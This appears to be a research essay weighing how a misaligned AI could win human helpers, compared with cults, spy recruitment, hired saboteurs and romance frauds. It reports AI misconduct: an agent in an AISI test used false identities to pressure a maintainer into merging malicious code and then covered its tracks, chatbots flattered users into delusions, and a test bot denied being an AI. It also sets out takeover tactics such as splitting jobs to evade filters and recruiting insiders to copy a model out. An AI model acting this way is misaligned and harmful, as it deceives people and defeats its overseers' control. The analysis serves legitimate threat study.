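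However, 17 of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, a much larger share than among patients with psychotic disorders who had used chatbots harmlessly (3 of 17). This could mean that chatbots help to start some episodes, or that people in the early stages of psychosis turn to chatbots to make sense of strange new experiences before they have a diagnosis or a doctor to ask. Most of the 28 already had some psychiatric history, and records showed that 25 had taken psychiatric medication.

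Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. The timing doesn't settle whether GPT-4o contributed to these cases, because more than half of the study period fell after the release and chatbot use was growing throughout.

Individual cases often have several plausible causes. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had also contributed to his illness. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that sycophancy and false output do harm when the user is already vulnerable and uses the chatbot intensively. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that present evidence is not enough to establish that chatbots cause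 or worsen psychosis.

That conclusion is right about psychosis as an illness, but it would be too cautious about false beliefs in general, because experiments show that AI can strengthen them. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues was too small to detect a rare illness. If chatbots triggered psychosis in 0.07% of users, only one or two cases would be expected among the trial's 2,028 daily users. Researchers could learn more by checking whether new cases become rarer after a company replaces a sycophantic model with one that challenges delusions.

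### Whether an AI could do this on purpose

A chatbot that only flatters a user doesn't control where a delusional spiral leads. To use a spiral for its own ends, a misaligned AI would have to choose what the person believes and then direct how they act on it. The known cases are not a good test of whether an AI could do either.

The beliefs in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied varied widely. Nine of the 19 people developed baseless scientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light, and one tried to found a church. The experiments on conspiracy theories don't provide the missing evidence, because the participants had named the theories themselves.

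In the mathematical model, a chatbot could easily choose which falsehood a user came to believe. If it reported a true fact in favour of that falsehood whenever it had one, an unsuspecting user would hear about 64 reports for the falsehood and 36 against it over 100 rounds, a lead of 28 when 12 is enough to convince her. But a real user would probably notice a chatbot that kept contradicting her, and covert arguments against people's political views had almost no effect over eight weeks. As with propaganda, finding people whose ideas already suited the AI would probably be easier than changing people's beliefs.

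All 19 people treated their chatbot as sentient at some point, and fear that someone would erase it was a consistent theme. Some wrote elaborate messages to restore its personality in new conversations, and in one case the chatbot wrote such a message when asked. A misaligned AI trying to survive might benefit from this kind of help. But these people had all suffered serious harm, so their cases can't show how often attachment leads to such efforts.

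The cases also don't suggest that a chatbot could direct someone in this state. One person came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, spoke of killing its employees, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. People in such distress need care, and their actions are hard to predict. An AI that needed someone to do careful work in secret would find a healthy person more useful, if that person was fond of it and their colleagues still trusted them.

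Researchers could not ethically try to make people delusional. They could test a milder version by having a companion chatbot spend a month promoting a harmless belief to a user, such as a theory about who wrote an obscure poem, and then ask the user for a series of small favours.

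## Cults, charismatic leaders and AI-centred religions

People whom a chatbot has made delusional are unlikely to be reliable helpers, but some religious leaders have persuaded healthy, capable people to work for them for years. Many scholars avoid the word "cult", which is usually an insult, and use "high-demand group" for a group that asks its members to commit extensive time, money, obedience and social ties. These groups are among the closest human examples of persuasion that leads to lasting service.

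In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber distinguished the authority of a charismatic leader from that of a king, whom people obey out of tradition, or an official, whom they obey because of rules. Charismatic authority depends on followers' belief that the leader has exceptional gifts, and it disappears if they stop believing. This definition could apply to an AI as well as to a human.

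A charismatic leader can attract devoted followers without being popular. In the late 1970s, a survey asked just over a thousand Americans how they felt about 155 people, including Sun Myung Moon, the Korean founder of the Unification Church. According to *The Unification Church*, only 3% had not heard of him and only 1% admired him. Nobody on the list had fewer admirers, yet Moon's followers included Americans who worked for his church full-time. An AI could likewise gain a devoted following even if most people disliked it.

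### Why people join

According to the "brainwashing" account, a group can break down a person's judgement through isolation, exhaustion and constant pressure, then implant new beliefs. If this worked on almost anyone, an AI that learned the technique could recruit almost anyone it could reach. The sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark proposed a different explanation in 1965, after observing some of Moon's early American followers. Converts were typically already looking for religious answers, made friends with members, and had few close ties to outsiders who might object.

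The Unification Church's workshops are a good test of the brainwashing account, because the hosts never left guests alone and showered them with compliments. For her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker counted how many people stayed. According to a 1984 review in The Spectator, 10% of the people who agreed to attend a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. A summary quoted in Wikipedia's article on the book reports that fewer than 25% joined for more than a week and 5% were still full-time members after a year. It also reports that fewer than 1 in 200 of all visitors to the church's centres were still in the movement two years later.

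In both summaries, the great majority left. Critics of the church reply that 4% is very high for a single weekend, given that these people became full-time missionaries. That is a fair point, although the guests had chosen to attend and some might have joined without any pressure. The figures are strong evidence against a technique that works on everyone, but they don't rule out that the workshops strongly influenced a few people.

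The psychiatrist Marc Galanter tested guests during the Unification Church's 21-day workshops and reported in *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980) that 71% left after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the group than those who dropped out late, but they did not accept the church's beliefs more or feel closer to the group. Friends and family may have drawn the others back, or people with weak ties may have had less to give up. Either way, an AI that convinced someone of its cause could still fail to keep them if they had close friends or family.

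Low success rates would matter less to an AI than to human missionaries. A movement that keeps 1 visitor in 200 needs 200,000 visitors to gain 1,000 members. That is a lot of people to approach in the street, but a popular chatbot talks with far more every day. However, visiting a religious centre shows more interest than opening an app, and the missionaries could offer visitors new friends and somewhere to live.

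### What keeps members in

Strict demands can strengthen a group by driving less committed people away. Suppose 100 people attend a group's meetings but 30 of them do most of the work. If the group starts to require members to give up alcohol and spend every evening together, the other 70 may leave. The remaining 30 are then surrounded by committed members, which can make membership more rewarding. The economist Laurence Iannaccone used this kind of reasoning to explain why strict churches often thrive. The devotion of long-standing members is therefore partly a result of who stayed, which makes it weaker evidence of a leader's power to change people than it seems.

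Members who move into a shared house see less of their old friends and hear fewer objections. Commitment also tends to grow gradually. Someone who has given up their evenings may agree to give up a job, and each sacrifice makes it more painful to admit that the earlier ones were a mistake. Charles Laughead, a doctor who lost his university post for promoting a prophecy about flying saucers, told a fellow believer in December 1954 that he had "cut every bridge" and added, "I can't afford to doubt."

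### When Prophecy Fails

The fellow believer was actually Henry Riecken, a psychologist. He and his colleagues Leon Festinger and Stanley Schachter had infiltrated a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. The messages predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers.

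*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that the group had avoided publicity before that date. When no flood came, Martin announced that the group's goodness had prevented it, and the believers began seeking converts with new energy. The book became a classic illustration of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts. On this theory, people who have sacrificed a great deal for a belief may try to reduce the discomfort by winning others over to it.

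In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. Martin's group had been seeking converts for months. Laughead sent letters about the prophecy to editors, and a magazine printed the first one, although the book says that apparently nobody did. The book also describes two strangers who came to Martin's house on separate occasions and heard her beliefs explained at length. It presents the earlier visit as part of a period of little recruitment and the later one as a sign of vigorous recruitment.

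The group also fell apart soon after the flood didn't come. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected aliens to pick her up physically. She taught new students for decades afterwards, but none of the 24 books of her teachings defends or even describes the prophecy.

The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. When he came back and said his doubts were gone, she cheered up and wrote the message saying the flood had been cancelled. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* notes that the researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group.

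The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly pays too little attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly answers that only continued belief in the prophecy itself would support the book. Kelly is right about what the book claimed, but Gulyas's point matters for AI because people whose AI broke a great promise might abandon it, still believe that AIs are conscious beings with secrets to reveal, and follow another one.

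An AI could not count on its followers to become more devoted after one of its predictions failed. Kelly cites studies of Pentecostal, Baha'i and Jehovah's Witness groups in which failed predictions weakened the group or its recruitment. He adds that researchers have overestimated how many groups survive, because groups that collapse are harder to find and study.

During the infiltration, one observer claimed to have dreamed that a luminous man rescued her from a flood, and Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. An AI could easily strengthen belief in the same way by running several online accounts, each posing as a stranger who had received the same revelation.

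### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo shows how dangerous a small number of devoted, skilled people can be. By 1995 its leader, Shoko Asahara, had around 10,000 followers in Japan, more than 1,000 of whom had given up their former lives to join its communes. Its members included chemists, doctors and engineers. On 20 March 1995 they released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. They had killed several people in an earlier sarin attack, and had also murdered a lawyer who opposed the group, along with his family.

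But its followers' devotion did not bring Aum power. Asahara and 24 of his followers stood for parliament in 1990, and all lost. The group also tried to make biological weapons but is not known to have killed anyone with them. Police raided its buildings two days after the subway attack and arrested Asahara within two months.

Aum is therefore a much better example of how a small group can cause a disaster than of how one can take over a country. If an AI recruited a few people to copy it to an outside server, their task would be far easier than either. The AI could also supply some of the technical knowledge for which Asahara had to recruit people. But Aum had money, buildings and members who lived together under its leaders' supervision, and an AI would have to obtain these through people.

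### Churches and online prophets

People have started several religious projects centred on AI. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, founded the church Way of the Future in 2015, which looked forward to the worship of a superhuman AI. He closed it a few years later and announced its revival in 2023. *Social (Cult)ure*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Link, describes the Church of Robotheism, whose followers share "sacred prompts" and believe they have awakened a god inside their chatbots. The piece gives no membership figures.

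The size of an online audience is a poor measure of belief. The University of Groningen's *Is AI a religion* describes a round-the-clock Twitch stream in which an AI Jesus answers questions. The stream had 87,100 followers, but one viewer asked which commandment was the most fun to break, and the AI Jesus promoted a Donkey Kong game.

Using AI for private guidance is much more common than worshipping it. In *The Guru in Your Pocket*, Shipley (2026), a scholar of religion, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about 1 in 10 American adults, and 1 in 5 of those under 30, said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Shipley thinks this gives AI a role that once belonged to therapists, spiritual advisers and religious communities. Few of these users are likely to consider their chatbot sacred, but they already turn to it for support or advice of the kind religious leaders offer.

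### Spiralism

In 2025 some people began to spread quasi-religious messages that their chatbots had largely written. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, looked through hundreds or possibly thousands of online accounts, mostly on Reddit, and named the belief system spiralism, after the symbol that kept recurring in the messages. She also described the usual course of events:

1. A user, nearly always of GPT-4o, announces that their chatbot has "awakened" as a persona, a character with its own name and personality.
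2. The user posts the persona's manifestos online, and their earlier interests disappear from their account.
3. The two start a project. Some users share "seeds", which are prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others save "spores", files that let the same persona continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Many create discussion groups or campaign for AI rights.
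4. The chatbot writes almost everything that appears under the user's name.

Phonandroid's *ChatGPT a créé une nouvelle religion qui a déjà des adeptes* reports that chatbots encouraged users to build a community and act as its spiritual guides. Lopez tried a few seed prompts on GPT-5, and about half produced the intended kind of persona.

Lopez estimated that there were about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*. She puts ChatGPT's daily users at about 190 million, which would mean roughly one case per 19,000 users. A case is an account that described such experiences, which does not show that its owner belonged to an organised group. Lopez could see only people who posted publicly. She thought heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism made someone more likely to be drawn in, but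 she had no comparison group.

Lopez compares the personas to parasites because most of them seemed to reinforce false beliefs while getting users to spread them. A commenter on her post objected that the users may be misguided altruists. Someone who believes that a conscious being is trapped and asking for help has an understandable reason to post its messages, just as Christians spread the Bible because they think it is true. Lopez agreed that many acted out of altruism or curiosity, but thought the chatbots had also inflated their self-importance.

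The psychiatrist Joe Pierre doubts that spiralism is a real religion or cult. He thinks people feed nonsense into a language model and get nonsense back, according to Dagens PS's *Spiralism*. This could explain where the texts came from, but not why people spent months distributing them.

It is harder to say whether an AI intended any of this. Lopez thinks most of it probably emerged without malicious intent. *Persona Parasitology* argues that a pattern of text and behaviour is spreading, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. If so, a persona could be sincerely friendly while the pattern harmed its users, because patterns that get people to post more will spread further whether or not the persona is friendly.

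The essay also predicts that variants specialised for different ways of spreading should appear, and that symbols such as the spiral should change faster than useful traits such as asking for AI rights. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against strong evolutionary pressure. Much of the news coverage in 2026 describes cases from 2025, so it can't show whether these predictions came true.

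Spiralism is the closest thing so far to an AI recruiting people, since users did weeks of unpaid work, often at their chatbots' suggestion. But nearly all the work was posting text and saving files, which is legal, takes little effort and is easy to stop. Some users recovered after catching their chatbot in an obvious lie.

### The lobster religion on Moltbook

AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, seem to have written some religious texts for other agents to read. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026 and had 1.5 million accounts and more than 2.3 million comments within four days. Agents appeared to found a religion there called Crustafarianism, a pun on crustaceans and Rastafarianism. Its Church of Molt has a website with pictures of lobsters.

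The 1.5 million accounts belonged to the whole site, so that number doesn't show how many agents took up the religion. People set up the agents and can tell them what to post, so the posts alone don't show how much the agents invented unprompted. Even if the agents invented all of it, this would be evidence of what language models write to one another, not of whether they can win human followers.

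### An AI compared with a human leader

| | Human leader | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Private attention | With 1,000 followers and ten hours a day, 36 seconds each | Long conversations with every follower |
| Age and scandal | Dies, and may be caught in an affair or a fraud | Doesn't age or have affairs, but saved conversations may expose it |
| Physical presence | Can live among followers | None |
| Shared life | Meetings, housing, jobs and marriages | Separate conversations, unless followers organise something |
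| Outside control | Nobody can rewrite the leader's personality | The developer can change or retire it |

Private attention is the AI's greatest advantage, but it can also divide followers. Those who hear the same sermon know that they share a belief, whereas a chatbot may tell each person something different. Lopez found a few personas that opposed spiralism, apparently because their users did. A revelation meant for one chosen person also loses much of its appeal once others have received it. Some users were upset to see their special insights on strangers' accounts and thought someone had stolen them.

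The lack of a shared life may be a greater handicap for AI-centred religions. If people join through friendships, a chatbot can act as the friend, but it can't provide a household or a circle of people who would notice if someone left. A spiralist who loses faith can close the app without losing their home and friends, as a member of a commune might.

An AI leader also depends on its developer. Spiralism declined noticeably in August 2025, and Lopez thinks the likely reason was OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o that month. The campaign that brought the model back shows that followers can resist such a decision for a while, and saved personas may outlast a particular model. But *Persona Parasitology* notes that developers replace models within months, so these personas may often die out.

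An AI could make up for some of these weaknesses by working through a human leader. Martin's followers gathered in her living room and obeyed aliens they knew only through the messages she wrote down. In the University of Chicago Divinity School's *Professor Doostdar on Divine Encounters with AI for Rolling Stone* (2025), the anthropologist Alireza Doostdar points to an older example, nineteenth-century séances in which people received "telegraphic messages" from the beyond. A human medium could hold the meetings and keep the group together after a developer retired the AI. But the followers might become loyal to the medium instead, and the medium could change any message he or she didn't like.

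## Recruiting operatives and running long deceptions

An AI that needed one person to approve a piece of code or carry a hard drive out of a building might recruit that person, as an intelligence service would, or deceive them over several months, as a fraudster would. Spies and fraudsters have long persuaded strangers to act against their own interests, and their failed schemes show where an AI doing the same might get caught.

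### How intelligence services recruit

A case officer is an intelligence officer who recruits and directs spies. Burkett (2013), in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, describes the work as a cycle of six steps:

1. Spotting: the officer identifies someone who might have what the service needs.
2. Assessing: the officer finds out what that person can reach and what might motivate them.
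3. Developing: the two build a relationship, and the officer sees how the person responds to small requests.
4. Recruiting: the officer asks the person to spy.
5. Handling: the officer trains the spy, sets tasks and collects the results.
6. Ending: the officer passes the spy to a colleague or breaks off contact.

Most of a case officer's work comes before and after asking someone to spy. According to Burkett, case officers spend many more hours writing up meetings, preparing for the next ones and looking for new recruits than they do on the street.

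American case officers traditionally explain why people agree to spy with the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion and ego. Burkett cites a study of Americans caught spying from 1947 onwards. In the first 32 years, 47% said they had spied for money, and among those exposed in the 1980s the figure was 74%. But people who spy for money may be easier to catch, because they tend to spend it. Ana Montes, an American analyst who believed in Cuba's cause, spied for Cuba without pay for more than 16 years.

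Burkett objects that MICE lists weaknesses that might start someone spying but doesn't explain why they continue for years. Blackmailed agents, for instance, tend to be resentful and do as little as they can. He prefers six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, three of which matter most here. People feel they should return a favour (reciprocity). They like to act consistently with what they have already done (commitment), so someone who has handed over a harmless internal phone book finds it easier to hand over a secret. They also do more for people they like. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet officer who spied for the CIA in the 1950s, needed money for a wife and a mistress, but his case officer also reminded him of his older brother.

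Cialdini's evidence comes largely from small everyday requests, such as a Boy Scout selling chocolate bars, and Burkett uses anecdotes to extend it to espionage. But if Burkett is right, a lack of money would not necessarily stop an AI from recruiting people. An AI may struggle to pay people or carry out a threat, but it can do favours, make small requests and be likeable in any conversation. Favours may be the least effective of these for an AI, since few people feel indebted to a program that helps everybody.

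### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames, the most damaging spy inside the CIA during the 1980s, volunteered. He was a CIA officer close to bankruptcy when he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and offered information for $50,000, meaning to do it only once. Victor Cherkashin, the embassy's head of counterintelligence, paid him and made no threats. Cherkashin said his main concern was Ames's safety, and that to protect him he needed to know who might expose him. Ames then wrote down the names of nearly all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union.

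CIA officers had worked to recruit or manage each person on that one-page list, and Ames's disclosure undid their work. Soviet authorities executed several of the people named. Ames went on spying for nine years and received an estimated $2.7 million. His official salary was less than $70,000, but he paid more than $500,000 in cash for a house and drove a $40,000 Jaguar to work. He was sentenced to life in prison in 1994.

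The CIA lost its sources because a colleague of their case officers knew their names, a risk the sources could not control. A misaligned AI on its developer's servers would have a similar problem. The developer might be able to read logs of its conversations with every helper, so one suspicious engineer could find the whole network.

### Hired saboteurs in Europe

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European countries expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026) relays officials' view that the expulsions pushed Russia towards "disposable" recruits, people it finds online and is willing to lose. Russia's position is a little like an AI's, since neither can easily meet recruits in person.

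The best public count is ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague. It covers 151 incidents linked to Russia between February 2022 and February 2026, including arson, vandalism and explosions, and 172 perpetrators. About 95% of the perpetrators had no formal connection with Russian intelligence. Almost all of them wanted money, including most of the 26 who openly supported the Kremlin. Recruiters often began with a simple task for a very small payment, then offered harder tasks for more money. At least 25 perpetrators were 21 or younger, and 44 had criminal records.

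Poland has suffered the most incidents. Its internal security agency opened 69 espionage investigations in 2024 and 2025, as many as in the previous three decades, and authorities arrested 62 people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026). Those numbers also include people who worked for Belarus or China and people who gathered information without sabotaging anything.

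Cheap recruits have often done poor work. Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports that using intermediaries saves Russia money but reduces competence and secrecy, and that European security services claim to have prevented more attacks than have succeeded. That claim may be too optimistic, because the services can count only the plots they know about. Russia's change in recruitment is better evidence of the poor work. The Polish agency says that Russia relied mainly on one-time recruits from the internet in 2023, but over the next two years moved towards organised criminals and former soldiers and police officers, and trained more of its recruits on Russian territory.

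Failure also hurts Russia less than it would hurt an AI. Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance, points out in The Times' *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even a failed attack creates fear and takes up security services' time. If a misaligned AI tried to copy itself to an outside server and failed, it would gain nothing and draw attention to itself.

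### Why a helper need not know the employer

Many of the youngest saboteurs did not know who was paying them. Others thought they were serving a cause of their own. After one arson attempt failed, Russian handlers offered a reward in a white supremacist chat group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house. In Britain, Russian-backed channels posed as right-wing extremists and offered money for attacks on mosques and police cars. Recruits needed only a reason to do the job, and the recruiter could give each of them whichever one suited them. OCCRP's *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* describes a recruitment post with footage of sabotage in Romania that never took place, which could have made the work look common and successful.

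An AI could do the same by presenting itself as a company, a charity or a fellow enthusiast. It could also divide a job so that nobody sees enough of it to object. One person might photograph a building, another might phone to ask about its opening hours, and a third might deliver a parcel there. Each task is ordinary, so screening them one at a time would give a website's operators no reason to refuse any of them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore argues that filters on such sites would have to check combinations of harmless-looking steps.

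But a helper who doesn't know the purpose of a task can't adapt sensibly when the plan goes wrong. Nearly all of the 26 Kremlin supporters knew whom they were working for. They often received several thousand euros, while most saboteurs who travelled to another country for a job got a few hundred. ICCT thinks Russia paid the supporters more because they would attempt more sophisticated attacks. An AI might likewise be able to hire strangers cheaply for errands but need someone who understands the job for difficult work inside a secure company, and perhaps someone who knows what the AI is and approves.

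### Websites where AI agents hire people

In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman opened, where AI agents could pay people to do things. Within two weeks it claimed 539,000 registered workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed all 303 job listings visible on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker. Software had posted 99 of the listings without using the ordinary web page, though a person could have been instructing the software.

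Some of the 99 listings that came from software read as if an AI had written them. An account called Clawdia posted a request for someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another, Bubo Dangerson, offered $90 to anyone who would design a robot shell and wrote, "I need a body." The site labelled the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from software, so workers couldn't tell from the label whether a client was a person.

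Mehta and Deshkumar also found requests that would help with fraud, such as opening accounts in bulk or impersonating someone in job interviews. They propose seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 listings with one false alarm. This result probably overstates how well the rules would work, since they wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, and a careful AI would choose its words better than these posters did.

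There is much less evidence that people did the work. The paper's figures are inconsistent, but on the most plausible reading, requesters had filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places they offered. One of the researchers applied for a job by following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot, but got no reply or payment.

The market still looked thin at the end of May. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings for real tasks, nearly all from RentAHuman, of which 404 were already cancelled. Only 72 were labelled as having an AI agent or bot as the client, and those came from 20 account names. Two rival sites had almost no listings. An AI can easily and legally advertise for human help, but neither study followed a job to completion, so they don't show how reliably it would get that help. An AI posing as a person could also use ordinary freelance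 sites, which have far more workers with a record of finished jobs.

### How long frauds work

Fraudsters have more experience than spies at winning a stranger's trust entirely through text. In romance-baiting, a supposed friend or lover gradually leads the victim into a fake investment. Criminal syndicates run these frauds from compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the staff are trafficking victims forced to work. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in or around the compounds and five fraud victims.

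Operators begin the fraud by messaging huge numbers of people. They soon drop anyone who has little money, replies rarely or keeps expressing doubts, so they can focus on the people most likely to trust them. They write to each remaining target every day for weeks or months, showing interest and describing an invented life. They encourage the target to move to a private messaging app, where the original platform can't detect the fraud and the relationship becomes more isolated.

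The fraudsters bring up money late and ask for small amounts at first. The victim makes a modest investment, sees it grow on a fake website, and can often withdraw some of it, which makes a larger investment seem reasonable. Once the victim has committed a great deal, withdrawals stop working and the fraudsters invent fees that the victim must supposedly pay to get the money back. The saboteurs' recruiters also started small and escalated, but a fraudster has an easier task in one respect, because he can disappear after taking the money, whereas a recruiter needs the person to keep working.

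Americans reported losing $929 million to romance and similar confidence frauds in 2025, and $8.6 billion to investment fraud, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). The report counts 23,159 romance complaints, so the average loss was about $40,000. The Federal Trade Commission, a separate American agency, received reports of $7.9 billion in investment losses out of $15.9 billion for all fraud (The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*). Adding the two agencies' figures could count some losses twice, because some victims may have complained to both. Romance-baiting can also count as either romance or investment fraud, and many victims never report anything.

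These losses show that some people will hand over their savings to someone they have never met, but not how often the method works, because nobody knows how many people the fraudsters contacted. AI's role is also uncertain. PPC Land reports that complaints mentioning AI accounted for $19 million of romance losses (about 2%) and $632 million of investment losses (about 7%), but the FBI believes many victims don't realise AI was involved.

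### A language model against human operators

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model could carry out the middle, trust-building stage of a romance-baiting fraud. They told 22 volunteers to expect a week of getting to know two people over WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was actually a program built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program added typing delays and small mistakes to its messages and denied being an AI. Both the person and the program kept the conversation platonic, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

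The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human, and 46% installed the AI's app, compared with 18% who installed the human's. They sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI. One volunteer described it as "a very good listener", and another called its company "almost addictive".

The gap in compliance is less certain than it looks. Among 22 people, these percentages mean about 10 installed the AI's app and 4 installed the human's. Chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all 4 people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The apps also differed, as the human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who had neither a professional's experience nor a trafficked worker's fear of punishment.

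Installing a free app that a friendly acquaintance recommends is also a small favour. The experiment is good evidence that a 2025 model could keep up a false identity for a week and seem better company than an amateur. It provides much less evidence about whether the AI could then have got the volunteers to risk their savings or their jobs.

The syndicates seem to find AI helpful but not yet a replacement for workers. All 34 insiders whom the team interviewed about AI from late 2024 said they used ChatGPT every day, for tasks such as translating messages or drafting replies. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of staff handled the conversations that come before the main theft, work that a language model could take over. Insiders said forced labour was still cheaper than access to the models. The syndicates also left the final stage to their most skilled staff, because one mistake there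 could waste weeks of work.

### An AI that put pressure on a software maintainer

In all of the cases above, people directed the deception. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found an AI agent doing something similar without instructions to deceive. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes tests of several models' hacking skills on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

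In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under another name.

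AISI had made this behaviour easier by giving the agents open internet access and having the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI isn't sure whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent was trying to complete the task that AISI had set, not seeking power for itself.

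Even so, this fills part of a gap in the persuasion experiments, where researchers had told the models to persuade. Here the agent turned to deception because it looked useful. Its attempt at recruitment was clumsy, however, because it skipped the months of friendship and went straight to a stranger whose job included checking code for problems. An agent that had first spent a year contributing useful fixes would have been much harder to refuse. AISI also found that one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others, and that later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. An AI could therefore continue a deception after the copy that started it had stopped running.

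### Which limits an AI would remove

An AI would save the most effort on conversation, since it could get to know thousands of people at once and stay patient for months without the burnout that ends some spies' careers. Because most approaches fail, this would help it most at the beginning, when a human case officer or fraudster has to decide whom to drop. Police also can't arrest an AI or expel it from a country, though its developer can still switch it off.

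Checking that people have done what they promised remains difficult. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the listings required photographs as proof and 31% required workers to prove their identity. People can fake photographs, increasingly with AI, and anyone who has to show identification for a $25 errand may start to wonder who is asking. Digital tasks can be easier to check. If an engineer copies an AI to an outside server, for example, the copy can confirm its arrival by running there.

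An AI could make a physical task more likely to succeed by hiring several people to do it independently, but this makes the plan harder to hide. Suppose a plan has ten steps and a hired stranger does each one properly 80% of the time. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With two people working independently on every step, a step fails only if both people fail, so the chance that all ten succeed rises to about 66% (0.96¹⁰). But now 20 people might go to the police instead of 10. If each has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report rises from 18% to 33%. These numbers are invented, but any recruiter with unreliable helpers faces the same tradeoff.

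Payments leave a trail, but that trail is a limited safeguard. Redlowska notes that money moves quickly through cryptocurrency and informal cash services, while legal cooperation between countries moves slowly. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that scam-linked accounts laundered more than $75 billion in cryptocurrency over four years and that police catch fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators. However, the scam syndicates have money launderers, and managers who secure protection from local authorities. An AI would have to recruit or hire people for that work too, and a plan that takes months gives investigators time to catch up.

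Helpers can also expose an operation by talking. About 90% of the saboteurs in ICCT's data worked with at least one other person, and friends often recruited friends, so one arrest could lead to others. An AI that kept its helpers apart would still depend on each one staying silent. An employee who discovers that a friend of six months is an AI has good reason to feel betrayed, and could show their messages to the security team.

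## Willing allies and divided opponents

A misaligned AI would gain a lot from people who knowingly helped it, because they would have no deception to discover. They might think AI ought to replace humanity, or that people are mistreating AI. They might want a reward, hate the present order, or expect the AI to win. An AI could also benefit from people who would never help it, if it could stop them from acting together.

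### People who want a successor

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. In Platt's *Superhumanism*, a 1995 Wired interview, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that by 2040 robots would do every job better than people. He expected that machines left unsupervised in space would later outgrow humanity and take over the Earth, and that the takeover would be "swift and painless". He called the robots "a continuation of us" and compared them to a new generation of children.

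But Moravec did not want machines to seize power from people who were trying to control them. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) proposed letting only humans vote and designing robots to enjoy serving them. If a robot-run company went rogue, the others would have to suppress it, by force if necessary. People who wanted to turn themselves into superhuman machines would have to give up their legal rights and leave the planet. A misaligned AI that escaped its developer today would be the kind of rogue he wanted suppressed.

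The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI through rewards, thinks succession is inevitable. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

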